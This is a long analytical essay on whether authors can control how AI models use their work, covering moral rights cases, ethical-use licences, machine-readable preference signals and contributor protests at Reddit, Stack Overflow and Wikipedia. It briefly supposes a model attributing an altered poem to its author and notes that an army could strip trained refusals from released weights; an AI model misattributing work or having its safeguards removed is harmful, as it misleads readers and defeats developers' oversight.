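Russell DaSilva, in the *Bulletin of the Copyright Society of the U.S.A.* (1980), lists four moral rights in French law, where the idea began. An author can decide whether to publish a work, withdraw or change it after publication, claim authorship of it (and disown works that others falsely credit to her), and stop others from altering or mutilating it. The right of withdrawal might appeal most to the poet, but William Strauss, in a 1959 study for the U.S. Copyright Office, points out that a French author must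 first compensate whoever has acquired the rights, which may cost more than she can afford.

Most countries have joined the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that has protected the right of integrity since 1928. The original wording, reprinted in the *Year book of motion pictures* (1930), covered only "deformation, mutilation or other modification" of a work. In Brussels in June 1948, the member countries added "any other action in relation to the said work", according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The French delegation had pushed for a wider right. The current wording, in WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1979), is "other derogatory action".

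A claim under Article 6bis of the treaty therefore requires an author's own work, a distortion of it or other derogatory action in relation to it, and harm to her honour or reputation. In practice, people usually must also connect the work with her, since otherwise her reputation could hardly suffer. National laws vary a good deal.

| Country | What an author may object to | Harm she must show | Important limits |
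|---|---|---|---|
| France | Any failure to respect the work, including its spirit | None in particular | The right never expires, and it passes to heirs |
| Germany | Distortion or other impairment of the work | A risk to her legitimate intellectual or personal interests in it | Courts weigh her interests against the user's |
| UK | "Derogatory treatment", meaning harmful additions, deletions, alterations or adaptations | Distortion, mutilation or other harm to honour or reputation | She can waive the right, and it doesn't cover computer programs |
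| Canada | Changes to the work, or its use in association with a product, service, cause or institution | Harm to honour or reputation | She can waive the right |
| US (Visual Artists Rights Act) | Changes to certain paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs | Harm to honour or reputation, in most cases | Covers only single copies and signed editions of up to 200 |

American novelists and poets have no federal right of integrity in their books. Foreign authors can sometimes rely on French law when their work is used in France. Strauss describes a 1958 case in which a Paris court protected Charlie Chaplin after a company showed his silent film *The Kid* with music and subtitles he hadn't approved.

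### Soviet music in an anti-Soviet film

In May 1948 Twentieth Century-Fox released *The Iron Curtain*, a spy film about a Soviet defector in Canada. About 45 of its 87 minutes had music by Dmitri Shostakovich, Sergei Prokofiev, Aram Khachaturian or Nikolai Myaskovsky, and the opening credits named all four. The studio didn't need a licence to use the music in America, because the Soviet Union and the United States had no copyright agreement. The composers objected to the film's politics and sued in New York to stop it, arguing that it made them look disloyal to their country.

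In *Shostakovich v. Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corp* (1948), the composers claimed defamation, invasion of privacy, deliberate injury and a breach of their moral right over a film that used their music. Justice Edward Koch rejected all four claims. He held that using music which anyone was free to use didn't imply that the composers supported the film. He also couldn't find a standard for judging the moral right. As DaSilva reports, he asked whether it should be "good taste, artistic worth, political beliefs, moral concepts", or something else. An appeal court upheld the decision in 1949.

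The Soviet government then gave the rights in the music to Le Chant du Monde, a French publisher with ties to the French Communist Party, so that it could sue in Paris. In January 1953 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled against Fox, banned the film in France and awarded damages.

This is the closest precedent for the poet, because the composers complained about the purpose their music served. Other French courts had also protected authors against unwelcome contexts. In cases from Strauss's study, one court held that nobody could use a work of art in commercial advertising without the artist's consent. Others stopped a company from printing an artwork on a cheese label and objected to a film that placed Igor Stravinsky's serious music next to a Viennese waltz.

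But the French victory over Fox is weaker support for her than it appears, because the publisher may have won partly on ordinary copyright, which would have let it object even to an unlicensed film that praised Stalin. A 1954 copyright journal in the archive of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, lists the decision under the protection of foreign works. A later French ruling in the dispute, reported in *Société Fox Europa and American Twentieth Century Fox* (1970), concerned whether Soviet copyright had effect in France.

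It is also unclear how far the objection was the composers' own. The Communist Party had publicly condemned all four for their music in February 1948, so they had good reason to fear any connection with the film. The historian Kiril Tomoff concluded that the Soviet government directed the New York lawsuit. A right to object to a work's political use can protect an author's convictions, but a government with power over the author can also exploit that right.

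Scholars disagreed about the New York decision at the time. Sidney Post Simpson and Bernard Schwartz thought the composers had a valid complaint about the use of their music for politics they rejected. Strauss replied in 1955 that composers shouldn't be able to censor uses of their music on the basis of their own political views.

### What counts as harm to honour

The best-known case on honour is *Snow v. The Eaton Centre* (1982), from Canada. The artist Michael Snow's sculpture of 60 geese in flight hung in the Eaton Centre, a shopping mall in Toronto. For Christmas the mall tied red ribbons round the birds' necks. Snow said this made his work ridiculous, and compared it to putting earrings on the Venus de Milo. An Ontario judge ordered the mall to take the ribbons off, and held that an author's own opinion, if reasonable, counts in deciding whether he has suffered harm to his honour or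 reputation.

Later Canadian judges have asked for more objective evidence. In *Prise de parole v. Guérin* (1995), a novelist lost his moral rights claim over an unauthorised, shortened version of his book because he couldn't show that his reputation had suffered.

Snow's case supports part of the poet's argument, since a pacifist could reasonably feel that helping an army choose targets dishonours her. But she would still have to show that somebody had done something to her poems, as the mall did to Snow's geese.

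### Copying the poems into a training set

The poems are works and the developer has copied them, but distortion is much harder to show. The developer's software cuts each poem into tokens, but the words stay in the same order and no reader sees the result. If the software also removes the poet's name, she may have a claim under her separate right to be named as the author. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The forgotten moral rights in the age of AI* (2022) finds that training could quite easily trigger the right to be named in Australia, and possibly the right of integrity as well.

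The poet might argue that pretraining destroys her poem by reducing it to tiny adjustments to a model's parameters. Strauss describes a German case from 1912 in which a man disliked the naked sirens in a mural he had commissioned and had clothes painted on them. The court held that he could sell or destroy the mural but couldn't change it. German courts have since accepted that destroying a work can sometimes infringe the artist's rights. But destruction matters mainly when there is only one copy, and her book is still intact.

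The poet would also struggle to show harm, because a private dataset doesn't change what readers think of her. Her complaint at this stage is mostly that nobody asked her, which is a consent claim. Her chances are slightly better in France, where she wouldn't have to prove harm to her reputation, but she would still have to persuade a judge that an exact copy in a private dataset fails to respect the poem.

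European developers who are allowed to copy a work may still be bound by its author's moral rights. EU copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the Kluwer post notes that these exceptions don't cover moral rights, which EU law largely leaves to each member state.

### Producing a distorted version

Suppose a user asks a model for one of a poet's anti-war poems, and the model produces most of it, under her name, with a new last verse that celebrates the war. The poet would have about as strong an integrity claim as an author could have, because the work is recognisable, the change reverses its meaning, and the altered version is publicly linked to her name if the user shares it. A British court would also ask whether the developer had communicated the altered poem to the public, which is debatable if only one user saw it.

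A Munich court considered a fairly similar situation when GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. In November 2025 the court upheld most of GEMA's claims, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court found copyright infringement both in this output and in the lyrics memorised in the models' parameters. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the prompts.

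The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law. The court dismissed only the complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the authors.

The dismissal is weak evidence of how a German court would treat a claim under the right of integrity in the copyright statute, because GEMA had based this complaint on the general right of personality, which protects people whether or not they are authors. Another part of the ruling may help the poet. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the original elements of the lyrics were always recognisable in the output. An author needs that kind of recognition to show that a distorted work is hers. The judgment may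 not be final, since Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

If the model wrote a new war poem in her style and put her name on it, the right of integrity would not help her, because the model would not have altered any of her own poems. She would need the right to disown false attributions, which French and Australian law recognise. If the model imitated her style without using her name or her words, neither right would help.

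People can also use AI to distort a work in ways unrelated to training. In August 2025 the Indian company Eros re-released the 2013 film *Raanjhanaa* with a happy ending made using AI, over the objections of its director, Aanand L. Rai. His complaint was about the change to the finished film and did not depend on whether any model had trained on it.

### Using the model for purposes she rejects

The poet objects mainly to the military's use of the model, even if the model never reproduces a line of her work. The Kluwer post discusses a comparable example, in which a photographer who opposes public surveillance puts a picture of a friend on Facebook. A developer uses the picture to train face recognition software, and the police use the software to arrest the friend at a protest.

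Under Australian law, the photographer would struggle to show damage to her reputation, because the public is unlikely to think less of her. She might be able to show harm to her honour, which an Australian court has interpreted broadly. But she would probably lose anyway, because the law excuses "reasonable use". The post leaves open what would happen in France and Germany, which have no such broad defence.

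The poet must also explain how the military is using her poems at all. Under the Munich ruling, a memorised text is in the model, but a model doesn't memorise most of the text it is trained on. A week before that ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it was trained on. If nobody can get her poems out of the model, she would have to argue that using the model to choose a target is a derogatory action "in relation to" poems the model doesn't contain. Shostakovich had a much easier case to make, because audiences heard his music and saw his name on the screen.

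Canadian law has the most useful wording for a poet whose work trained an army's model, because it covers using a work in association with a cause or institution. If the army advertised that its model had learned from her poems, she would have a good claim. A public list of training works would make the connection easier to prove, but few people who saw her name among hundreds of thousands would think she supported the army.

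### An individual veto

Courts can already use the right of integrity to stop recognisable distortions of a work. They could extend the right to a model's purposes, but then the poet and the novelist with a daughter in the army could bring opposite claims. In each case, a judge would have to answer Koch's question about the proper standard.

French courts have become more cautious about such vetoes. The heirs of the composer Francis Poulenc and the writer Georges Bernanos objected to a Munich opera production with a radically different final scene. The defence argued that nobody had changed the words or the music, according to *The Paris Court of Appeals Gives Freedom of Expression the Ax*. The appeal court sided with the heirs, and the DVD of the production went off sale. France's highest civil court then ruled for the director's freedom of expression, as *France's Highest Court Rules in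 Favor of Freedom of Expression of Director* reports. A judge asked to restrict a general-purpose model would have to consider the interests of many more people than an opera's audience.

Legislators could widen the right of integrity, but recent proposals have focused on permission and payment. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on works without permission in return for royalties. That month, French senators introduced a bill that would make it easier for rights holders to prove that a developer had used their works.

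Even a wider right would only let the poet forbid something. A judge might order the developer to stop producing the altered poem, leave her work out of future training sets or, in an extreme case, stop selling a particular model to the army. The right wouldn't let her choose how a model should weigh a user's privacy against a stranger's safety, because that choice doesn't affect her poems.

A poet may have some influence over how a model treats her own work. A developer that could face claims in France or Germany has a good reason to train its model to quote her poems accurately or decline to recite them, and to keep her name off verses she didn't write.

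## Can licences and preference signals govern what models do?

The pacifist poet could set a condition herself by publishing her poems under a licence that rules out military use. She could borrow the Hippocratic License, which Coraline Ada Ehmke first released in 2019 so that programmers could share code freely while forbidding its use in human rights abuses. The third version, in AboutCode's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021), defines "software" broadly enough to cover any copyrighted work and has an optional module that excludes any organisation "which conducts military activities".

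Suppose she posts her poems under this licence, with the military module. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies them. Somebody adds the copies to a dataset, a developer trains a model on it, a contractor builds the model into a targeting system, and an officer uses the system. Her condition affects the officer only if something binds each of these people in turn.

### From the poet's website to the targeting system

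A licence is a permission with conditions, so it binds only people who need the permission. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences for sharing creative work, says in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* that copyright law often permits AI training without a licence, which leaves licence conditions with "limited application to machine reuse". If an American court finds that training on the poems is fair use, the developer can ignore the military module because it never needed the licence. The poet is better off in the EU, where copyright owners can opt out of the exception for commercial text and data mining. If she did, a commercial developer would need her permission and would have to accept its condition.

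She could also put the condition in her website's terms of use, which can work as a contract. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and it is doubtful whether a company agrees to anything when its crawler collects a page.

The condition can also get lost in the dataset. The Hippocratic License requires anyone who passes on a work to pass on the licence too, but people who share data and models often keep poor records. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, using datasets and models from Hugging Face, where developers share them. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one item had an unknown licence. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a condition, but a company can't follow a condition it doesn't know about. Even an accurate label for a whole dataset might not mention the terms one poet set.

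The Hippocratic License is meant to bind anyone who uses a "derivative work", but whether a trained model is one depends on copyright law. Going by the Munich and London rulings, the poet's condition might still apply to a poem the model has memorised, but probably not to the many others it hasn't.

After training, the developer's contract terms bind the contractor, and the contractor's terms or the army's own rules bind the officer. A developer that had accepted the poet's condition could write it into its contracts with customers, but one that never needed her licence has no legal reason to do so. The poet usually can't enforce a contract between other people.

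### Licences that forbid particular uses

The Hippocratic License has many conditions besides the military one. Licensees must not "hold any person in slavery, servitude, or forced labor", for example, or subject anyone to arbitrary interference with their privacy. Optional modules exclude participants in mass surveillance, fossil fuel companies and anyone who supplies goods or services to the police. Some of these exclusions depend on who the user is, regardless of what they do with the work. Read literally, the police module would stop a bakery that delivers sandwiches to a police station from using the code to take customers' orders.

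Under the Hippocratic License, a licensee that breaks the ethical conditions has 30 days after notice to fix the breach before it loses its rights. The licence also tries to let people harmed along a licensee's supply chain sue. These terms could matter a good deal to a company that relies on the code, but they are a weak threat to a government. The FAQ in a preview copy of *The Hippocratic License* website concedes that no licence is likely to be enforceable against a state that violates human rights. The aim is to cause "friction" for companies that help such states.

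Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) apply the same idea to models. These behavioural-use licences permit use except for listed purposes. The licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, forbids using it "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama bans promoting harassment and bullying, and Google's policy for its Gemma models bans content that encourages hatred.

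*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1 per cent had behavioural-use clauses and 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. An earlier study it cites found that the share with behavioural-use clauses had passed 20 per cent within 18 months of mid-2022. If the two figures are comparable, licences with these clauses have become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the total.

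McDuff and colleagues also studied 308 licences that people made with an online tool. Users rarely chose clauses about warfare, injury or death, which the researchers attributed to such outcomes being unlikely with generative models. That explanation is less convincing now, given Claude's reported use in the strikes on Iran.

The tool offers licences for models, source code and applications, but not for a book or a dataset. The developer normally sets the conditions of a RAIL, and the people whose work trained the model have no part in choosing them. The conditions govern what users may do, so a model can still write an abusive message that its licence forbids anyone to request.

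Enforcement is the main weakness. No court appears to have enforced a RAIL's use restrictions or the Hippocratic License. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking", since scanning software may detect that a company uses some code without showing what the company uses it for. They suggest that developers who can't trace violations may try to make their models perform badly in forbidden areas. A rule about use would then become part of the model's behaviour, but the developer would still have chosen the rule.

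### The open-source objection

Many programmers object to these licences on principle. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) explains that, under the Open Source Definition, a licence may not exclude any person or group, or restrict use in any field of endeavour. Anyone may therefore run open-source software for any purpose, including a bad one. In practice, the rule lets a hospital combine hundreds of open-source components without checking each programmer's moral views.

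In the Organization for Ethical Source's announcement of the third version, Ehmke replied that traditional open source rests on "the premise that technology is neutral". She argued that the adoption of open source by huge companies, governments and the military had shown the limits of that view. Her argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks programmers have a duty to serve every user. The Open Source Definition covers only what may be called open source, so it can't show that restricting use is wrong.

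The practical objection is stronger, especially for AI training. A company that dislikes one software library's conditions can usually choose another, but a model learns from millions of works. If a developer accepted every Hippocratic module that any contributor had chosen, it couldn't sell to armies, oil companies or anyone who supplies the police. Most developers would rather leave those contributors' works out.

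### What preference signals can express

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how a creator wants others to use a work. The oldest one in common use is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages it asks crawlers not to visit. *terms.txt* (2026) describes it as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Three newer projects try to let creators express more than robots.txt allows.

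| Project | Status | What a creator can express | Closest it comes to a model's purpose or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) AI preferences | Draft of August 2026, without consensus | Yes or no to training generative models, and yes or no to search | Permission to train models used only for search |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | Version 1.0, December 2025 | Permitted AI uses, kinds of user and countries, plus payment, credit and reporting | Exclusion of government users |
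| CC signals, from Creative Commons | Test version due in early 2027 | In the 2025 draft: credit, payment, support for the wider commons, or use only by open-source models | A requirement that the model be open |

The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, has the smallest vocabulary. Its draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) lets the poet write "train-ai=n, search=y". This refuses training for models that generate content, but allows search engines to list her poems and to train models used only for search. So the draft does let her distinguish one purpose from another, though this distinction is not one she cares much about. The group removed terms about AI output from its drafts because members disagreed over them, according to a summary of an IETF meeting.

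If she invented a label and wrote "train-ai=y, military=n", a developer's crawler would treat her statement as plain permission to train, because software that follows the draft must ignore labels it doesn't recognise. A later standard could add categories, but Keller and Thomson stress that anyone who receives a preference "has a choice" whether to follow it.

RSL is more ambitious, and its supporters include Reddit, Yahoo and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lets a publisher charge for each crawl, for each training run or whenever its content contributes to an answer. The publisher can also require reports on how a company uses the content. Optional extensions let websites demand proof of a licence or encrypt files, which helps them enforce a refusal.

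The poet could use RSL to prohibit government users, but this category explicitly covers whoever carries out the automated use, not whoever benefits from the output. The licence would bar an army from training on her poems but allow a private company to train on them and sell the model to the army. She could link to ordinary legal terms that forbid military use, but software working out her RSL permissions wouldn't take those terms into account.

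Creative Commons began with a similar idea and then largely changed its mind. Its 2025 proposal built on the IETF vocabulary to let creators refuse AI use except by developers who gave something back. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, complained that the proposal had no non-commercial option and no legal backing. After consulting its community, Creative Commons accepted in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power".

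Creative Commons is now developing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set enforceable conditions on access to their collections. Its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) mentions attribution, transparency and "other safeguards" that fit these institutions' public-interest missions. That wording might allow a condition on a model's purpose. But the tool is for these institutions, so the poet might have to persuade a poetry archive to act for her.

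None of the three projects has a standard term for what a model should refuse or for how it should weigh one person's interests against another's.

### Whether crawlers comply

Studies of robots.txt have found mixed compliance. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, with the mildest asking them to slow down and the strictest asking them to stay away altogether. Crawlers for search marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots varied widely. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respected the file. Some apparent violations came from bots impersonating those of other operators.

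More websites are restricting AI crawlers. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens covered by these restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent in the training collections it studied, and to over a quarter among the most actively maintained sites. A small site that blocks crawlers may lose visitors if doing so also makes it harder to find.

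These studies are decent evidence about whether bots visit pages they have been told to avoid. They don't show whether a developer got the same text elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it downloaded books from pirate libraries. A novelist also has no control over the robots.txt file of a site that pirates her book. There is no comparable evidence about whether developers would honour a condition on a model's purpose, because hardly anyone can yet express one in machine-readable form.

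### Requiring models to be open

Some people who share their work freely would like AI developers to do the same. Share-alike licences, including some from Creative Commons, require anyone who publishes an adaptation to release it on the same terms. Applied to AI, this rule would require a model trained on open work to be open too. The 2025 draft of CC signals came close to this rule. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it would have let creators limit use to models whose parameters were available under a free licence, and also insist on open development tools.

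In many cases, existing share-alike licences probably can't govern what a model does, because the developer may not need a licence to train and the model may not count as an adaptation. Adding a rule to these licences isn't simple either. Creative Commons doesn't let people call a work CC-licensed if they have added restrictions, because users need to be able to rely on the standard terms.

Even if share-alike licences worked for models, their condition on use would only require open access to the model. Contributors could then retrain a copy towards values they preferred, which could be very useful to a well-organised group, since a small number of post-training examples can change a model's priorities. But they would have no say over the version the developer runs.

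Releasing a model's parameters might make things worse for the pacifist poet. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a military customer. Once the parameters are public, an army can download them and remove any refusals the developer trained into the model.

### What would give a creator's terms more force

The most important change would be a law requiring developers to get permission before training on a work, such as the learnright that Pasquale and colleagues propose. A developer that wanted the work would then have to accept the creator's conditions. Creators would also need a public list of training works so that they could discover breaches, and a rule that anyone who passes on a dataset or model must pass on its conditions too.

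Law alone wouldn't give one poet much bargaining power, since her poems are easy to replace. When CC signals launched, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, the general counsel of Creative Commons, wrote: "A single preference, uniquely expressed, is inconsequential in the machine age." If thousands of poets adopted the same short clause against military use, a developer would have only one condition to understand and more to lose by refusing it. The developer might still value a military contract more than the poems. The poets' terms could then keep their work out of a model built for war, but couldn't stop the developer from building it.

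Creators could also use a licence to demand a say in how a developer governs its models. One module of the Hippocratic License requires a company to give 30 per cent of its board seats to workers who earn no more than twice the pay of its lowest-paid worker. A novelists' licence could require a developer to reserve seats for authors on any panel that revises its model's constitution. A developer would accept such a clause only if it needed those novels and couldn't lawfully train on them without the licence.

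## What happened when Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia contributors objected?

Between 2023 and 2025, contributors to Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia protested against decisions by the organisations that run those sites. They had more bargaining power than a single poet would, because the sites need volunteers to keep contributing. They had some success in changing the sites' rules, but much less when they objected to the sale of their posts.

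### Reddit's apps and Reddit's data

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's thousands of discussion forums, called subreddits. In April 2023 Reddit announced changes to its API, the interface through which outside software reads and posts to the site, including charges for heavy use. *Reddit and Stack Overflow Ask AI Devs to Pay for Data* reports that one aim was to make AI developers pay. But the charges also applied to the makers of independent mobile apps, which many users preferred to Reddit's own app and some moderators relied on for their tools.

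Almost 7,000 subreddits, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science, went private on 12 June 2023, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment that was running on Reddit at the time. The blackouts continued on and off all month. AI was one of Reddit's reasons for charging for API access, but the protesters mainly wanted to keep their apps and moderation tools.

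Moderators had won concessions in a similar protest in July 2015, when they closed many popular subreddits for about half a day. Social Media Collective's *What Just Happened on Reddit?* (2015) reports that within hours management promised better tools and communication. In 2023 Reddit exempted some accessibility apps and moderation tools, but it warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their subreddits closed. The charges took effect on 1 July, and several popular apps shut down.

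*Reddit Rehab* (2025) compared activity in the four months before June with activity from August to November. About half of the users who had openly threatened to leave stopped using their accounts. But this group was small, with about 75 members active on an average day before the protest and 41 afterwards. In the ten subreddits most popular with people who used the independent apps, the daily number of active users stayed at around 127,000.

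Reddit then began selling access to its data. Google pays about $60 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who list Reddit's users among the creators such deals leave unpaid. OpenAI made its own deal in May 2024 and also became a Reddit advertising partner. TechSpot reports that Reddit's shares rose 11 per cent on the news, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held a stake in Reddit worth around $750 million. OpenAI disclosed the stake and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent board had approved it.

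In a policy quoted in *PETLP* (2025), Reddit says that its main data customers include language-model makers that "share our values". The value it means is that public data isn't always free to use without restraint, which concerns how companies get data, not what their models do with it.

The sales provoked nothing on the scale of the blackout. Many users may not have noticed them. Pinar Yildirim, a professor quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Who Benefits in the Deal Between Reddit and OpenAI*, says the vast majority of people don't know that others can reuse what they post. The loss was also less visible than the closure of a favourite app, because selling an old post doesn't change what users see on the screen.

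### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the largest of 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. Users gain moderation powers as others upvote their posts, and they elect a few moderators with wider authority. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the network's 2023 strike using 2,070 online messages and 14 interviews.

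After ChatGPT's release, many new Stack Overflow users pasted in the chatbot's answers to collect points quickly, and moderators banned machine-written posts. On 29 May 2023 the company that runs the site privately told moderators to stop acting on suspected AI content. The next day it published a policy that didn't match those instructions.

The strike began on 5 June. Moderators stopped clearing spam and reviewing posts, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. The company had also stopped publishing its data dump, a free download of the network's posts, so the strikers added a demand that it resume. About a week into the strike, 113 of the network's 538 moderators had signed the open letter, according to strikers' figures published in DevClass.

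Wu and colleagues think the AI policy set off the strike but didn't cause it alone. Many contributors had distrusted the company since 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI wouldn't have led to a strike in 2015. The strikers' most general demand was that the company consult them before changing the rules.

The strikers got much of what they wanted. They elected three people to negotiate with three from the company, and the two sides announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove a post if it showed one strong sign of machine writing, or several weaker ones. The company promised to keep providing the data dump for free. It also agreed to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network.

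The negotiators outlined a way for moderators to rule that the company had broken its agreement with them. If they did, the company would have to reverse its action and apologise. Provisionally, such a ruling would need at least a fifth of all moderators to vote and 90 per cent of those voting to agree.

Of the three disputes, this is the strongest example of contributors winning a formal role in decisions. But the new rules covered machine-written text that people posted on the network, not what ChatGPT wrote elsewhere or which AI companies could buy the network's data. The company kept its plan to charge AI developers for access, although DevClass reports that some members thought this was hard to reconcile with the licence on their posts.

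### Why Stack Overflow's users couldn't take their answers back

On 6 May 2024 Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced a partnership. OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) says that OpenAI would use the site's content and community feedback to improve its models, and would credit the community within ChatGPT. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to develop its own products. In a comment that received 206 votes on the company's discussion site, one user asked whether the people who wrote the answers would get attribution, access to the trained model or part of the profit, but didn't ask whether they would have any influence over the model's behaviour.

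Some Stack Overflow users tried to delete their answers or replaced them with protests. The main complaint was the lack of consent, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that a user called Ben edited his most successful answers to keep them from OpenAI. The site reversed such edits and suspended people who made them. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) describes a seven-day ban and the moderators' view that posts are part of a collective work and that users may delete them only in exceptional cases.

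The protesters had so little control because of how their posts were licensed. Contributors keep the copyright in their posts, but they license them to everyone under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires adaptations to be shared under the same terms. Anyone may copy and adapt a post on those terms, even for profit, and the author can't revoke that permission. A moderator pointed out in the discussion on Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI* that contributors also give the company a separate licence, which it could use to charge OpenAI.

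Ben therefore couldn't withdraw his existing posts, even if he stopped writing new ones. Deleting them would have done little anyway, because years of data dumps were already in circulation. Another user noted that Common Crawl included Stack Overflow and that OpenAI had used the site's posts before it had any agreement with the site. The moderator replied that this was "a problem between you and OpenAI".

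The duty to give credit looks more useful to contributors. In 2023 Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argued that developers who trained on posts without crediting their authors were breaking the site's terms. But this duty, like the poet's ban on military use, doesn't bind a developer that can lawfully train without a licence. OpenAI's promise to give credit in ChatGPT came from its contract with Stack Overflow, which had current data to sell and a convenient way to deliver it.

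The licence did help contributors preserve and share the archive. The data dumps had resumed on 14 June 2023 after pressure from users, according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. In July 2024, the company moved the dumps behind a login, less than a year after promising to keep them free. heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reports that people downloading the files had to agree not to use them to train a language model. Contributors responded by sharing copies themselves.

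*Save the data dump* accused Stack Exchange of protecting its revenue, since the company was still selling the same posts to AI companies. The company said it wanted to stop developers from using the data without attribution. Both explanations could be true, because free downloads would weaken both its sales and its ability to demand credit. The notes to *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, an unofficial copy, also allege that the company inserted false data into some of its 2025 releases.

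Ben tried to keep his answers from an AI developer, while these contributors wanted the whole archive to stay open to everyone. A representative of Stack Overflow's contributors would have had trouble satisfying both.

### Wikipedia's summaries and Wikipedia's customers

The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia, but volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. On 2 June 2025 the foundation announced a two-week test on the mobile site that would show readers who opted in an AI-written summary at the top of some articles. According to ITC.ua's *Wikipedia suspends AI article summarization project*, the idea followed a discussion at the 2024 Wikimania conference about making articles easier to understand.

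Dozens of Wikipedia editors objected to the AI-generated summaries. One, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Another complained that editors wouldn't control the most prominent text on the page. The Wikimedia Foundation had paused the test by 13 June, when Lee (2025) reported the decision in *Wikimedia pauses AI summaries trial after backlash*.

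The editors won quickly and completely, but this is only modest evidence of their power, because a non-profit loses very little by abandoning a two-week experiment, whereas Reddit had a business plan to defend. The summaries came from a model made by the AI company Cohere, and the editors wanted them off their pages but weren't asking Cohere to change the model.

The foundation also sells AI companies a service, Wikimedia Enterprise, that supplies Wikipedia's content in a structured form suited to AI software. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too. Wikipedia's text is licensed under CC BY-SA, so these companies are paying for speed and convenience rather than permission.

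Wu and colleagues suggest that Stack Exchange could have earned money in the same way without restricting its free data. That would suit contributors who value openness, but it would give them little control over developers. If the Wikimedia Foundation ended a contract because Wikipedia's editors disliked how a model behaved, the developer could still download the encyclopedia.

### What gave contributors leverage

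The table compares the three sites on four points that could affect contributors' bargaining power.

| | Reddit | Stack Overflow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the platform | A company listed on the stock market | A private company | A non-profit foundation |
| Licence on posts | Users keep copyright but give Reddit broad rights, including the right to license posts to others | CC BY-SA, plus a separate licence to the company | CC BY-SA |
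| Formal decision procedures | Moderators run their own subreddits but have no vote on company policy | Elected moderators, with a right since 2023 to comment on binding policies | Public discussions among editors, who also help choose some of the foundation's trustees |
| Withholding future work | Possible, but the company can replace moderators and other users keep posting | Possible, and especially disruptive when moderators stop | Possible, and serious for a site that depends on volunteer editors |

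Ownership may explain some of the results. The Wikimedia Foundation gave way in less than two weeks, Stack Exchange gave way after an eight-week strike, and Reddit made only minor concessions. But the contributors wanted different things, and Reddit's concession in 2015 shows that a company can give way within hours. With only three sites, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from ownership and how much from how hard the demands were to meet.

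Formal procedures helped once a dispute had begun. Stack Exchange's moderators already had private channels, experience with elections and a public site for debating policy, so they could choose negotiators whom other strikers accepted. But the negotiators could not order anyone back to work, and each striker decided whether the agreement was good enough.

The most important difference is probably how much each host needed the work that people withheld. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that smaller sites could cope with five days without moderation, but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. Reddit could much more easily do without the people who threatened to leave.

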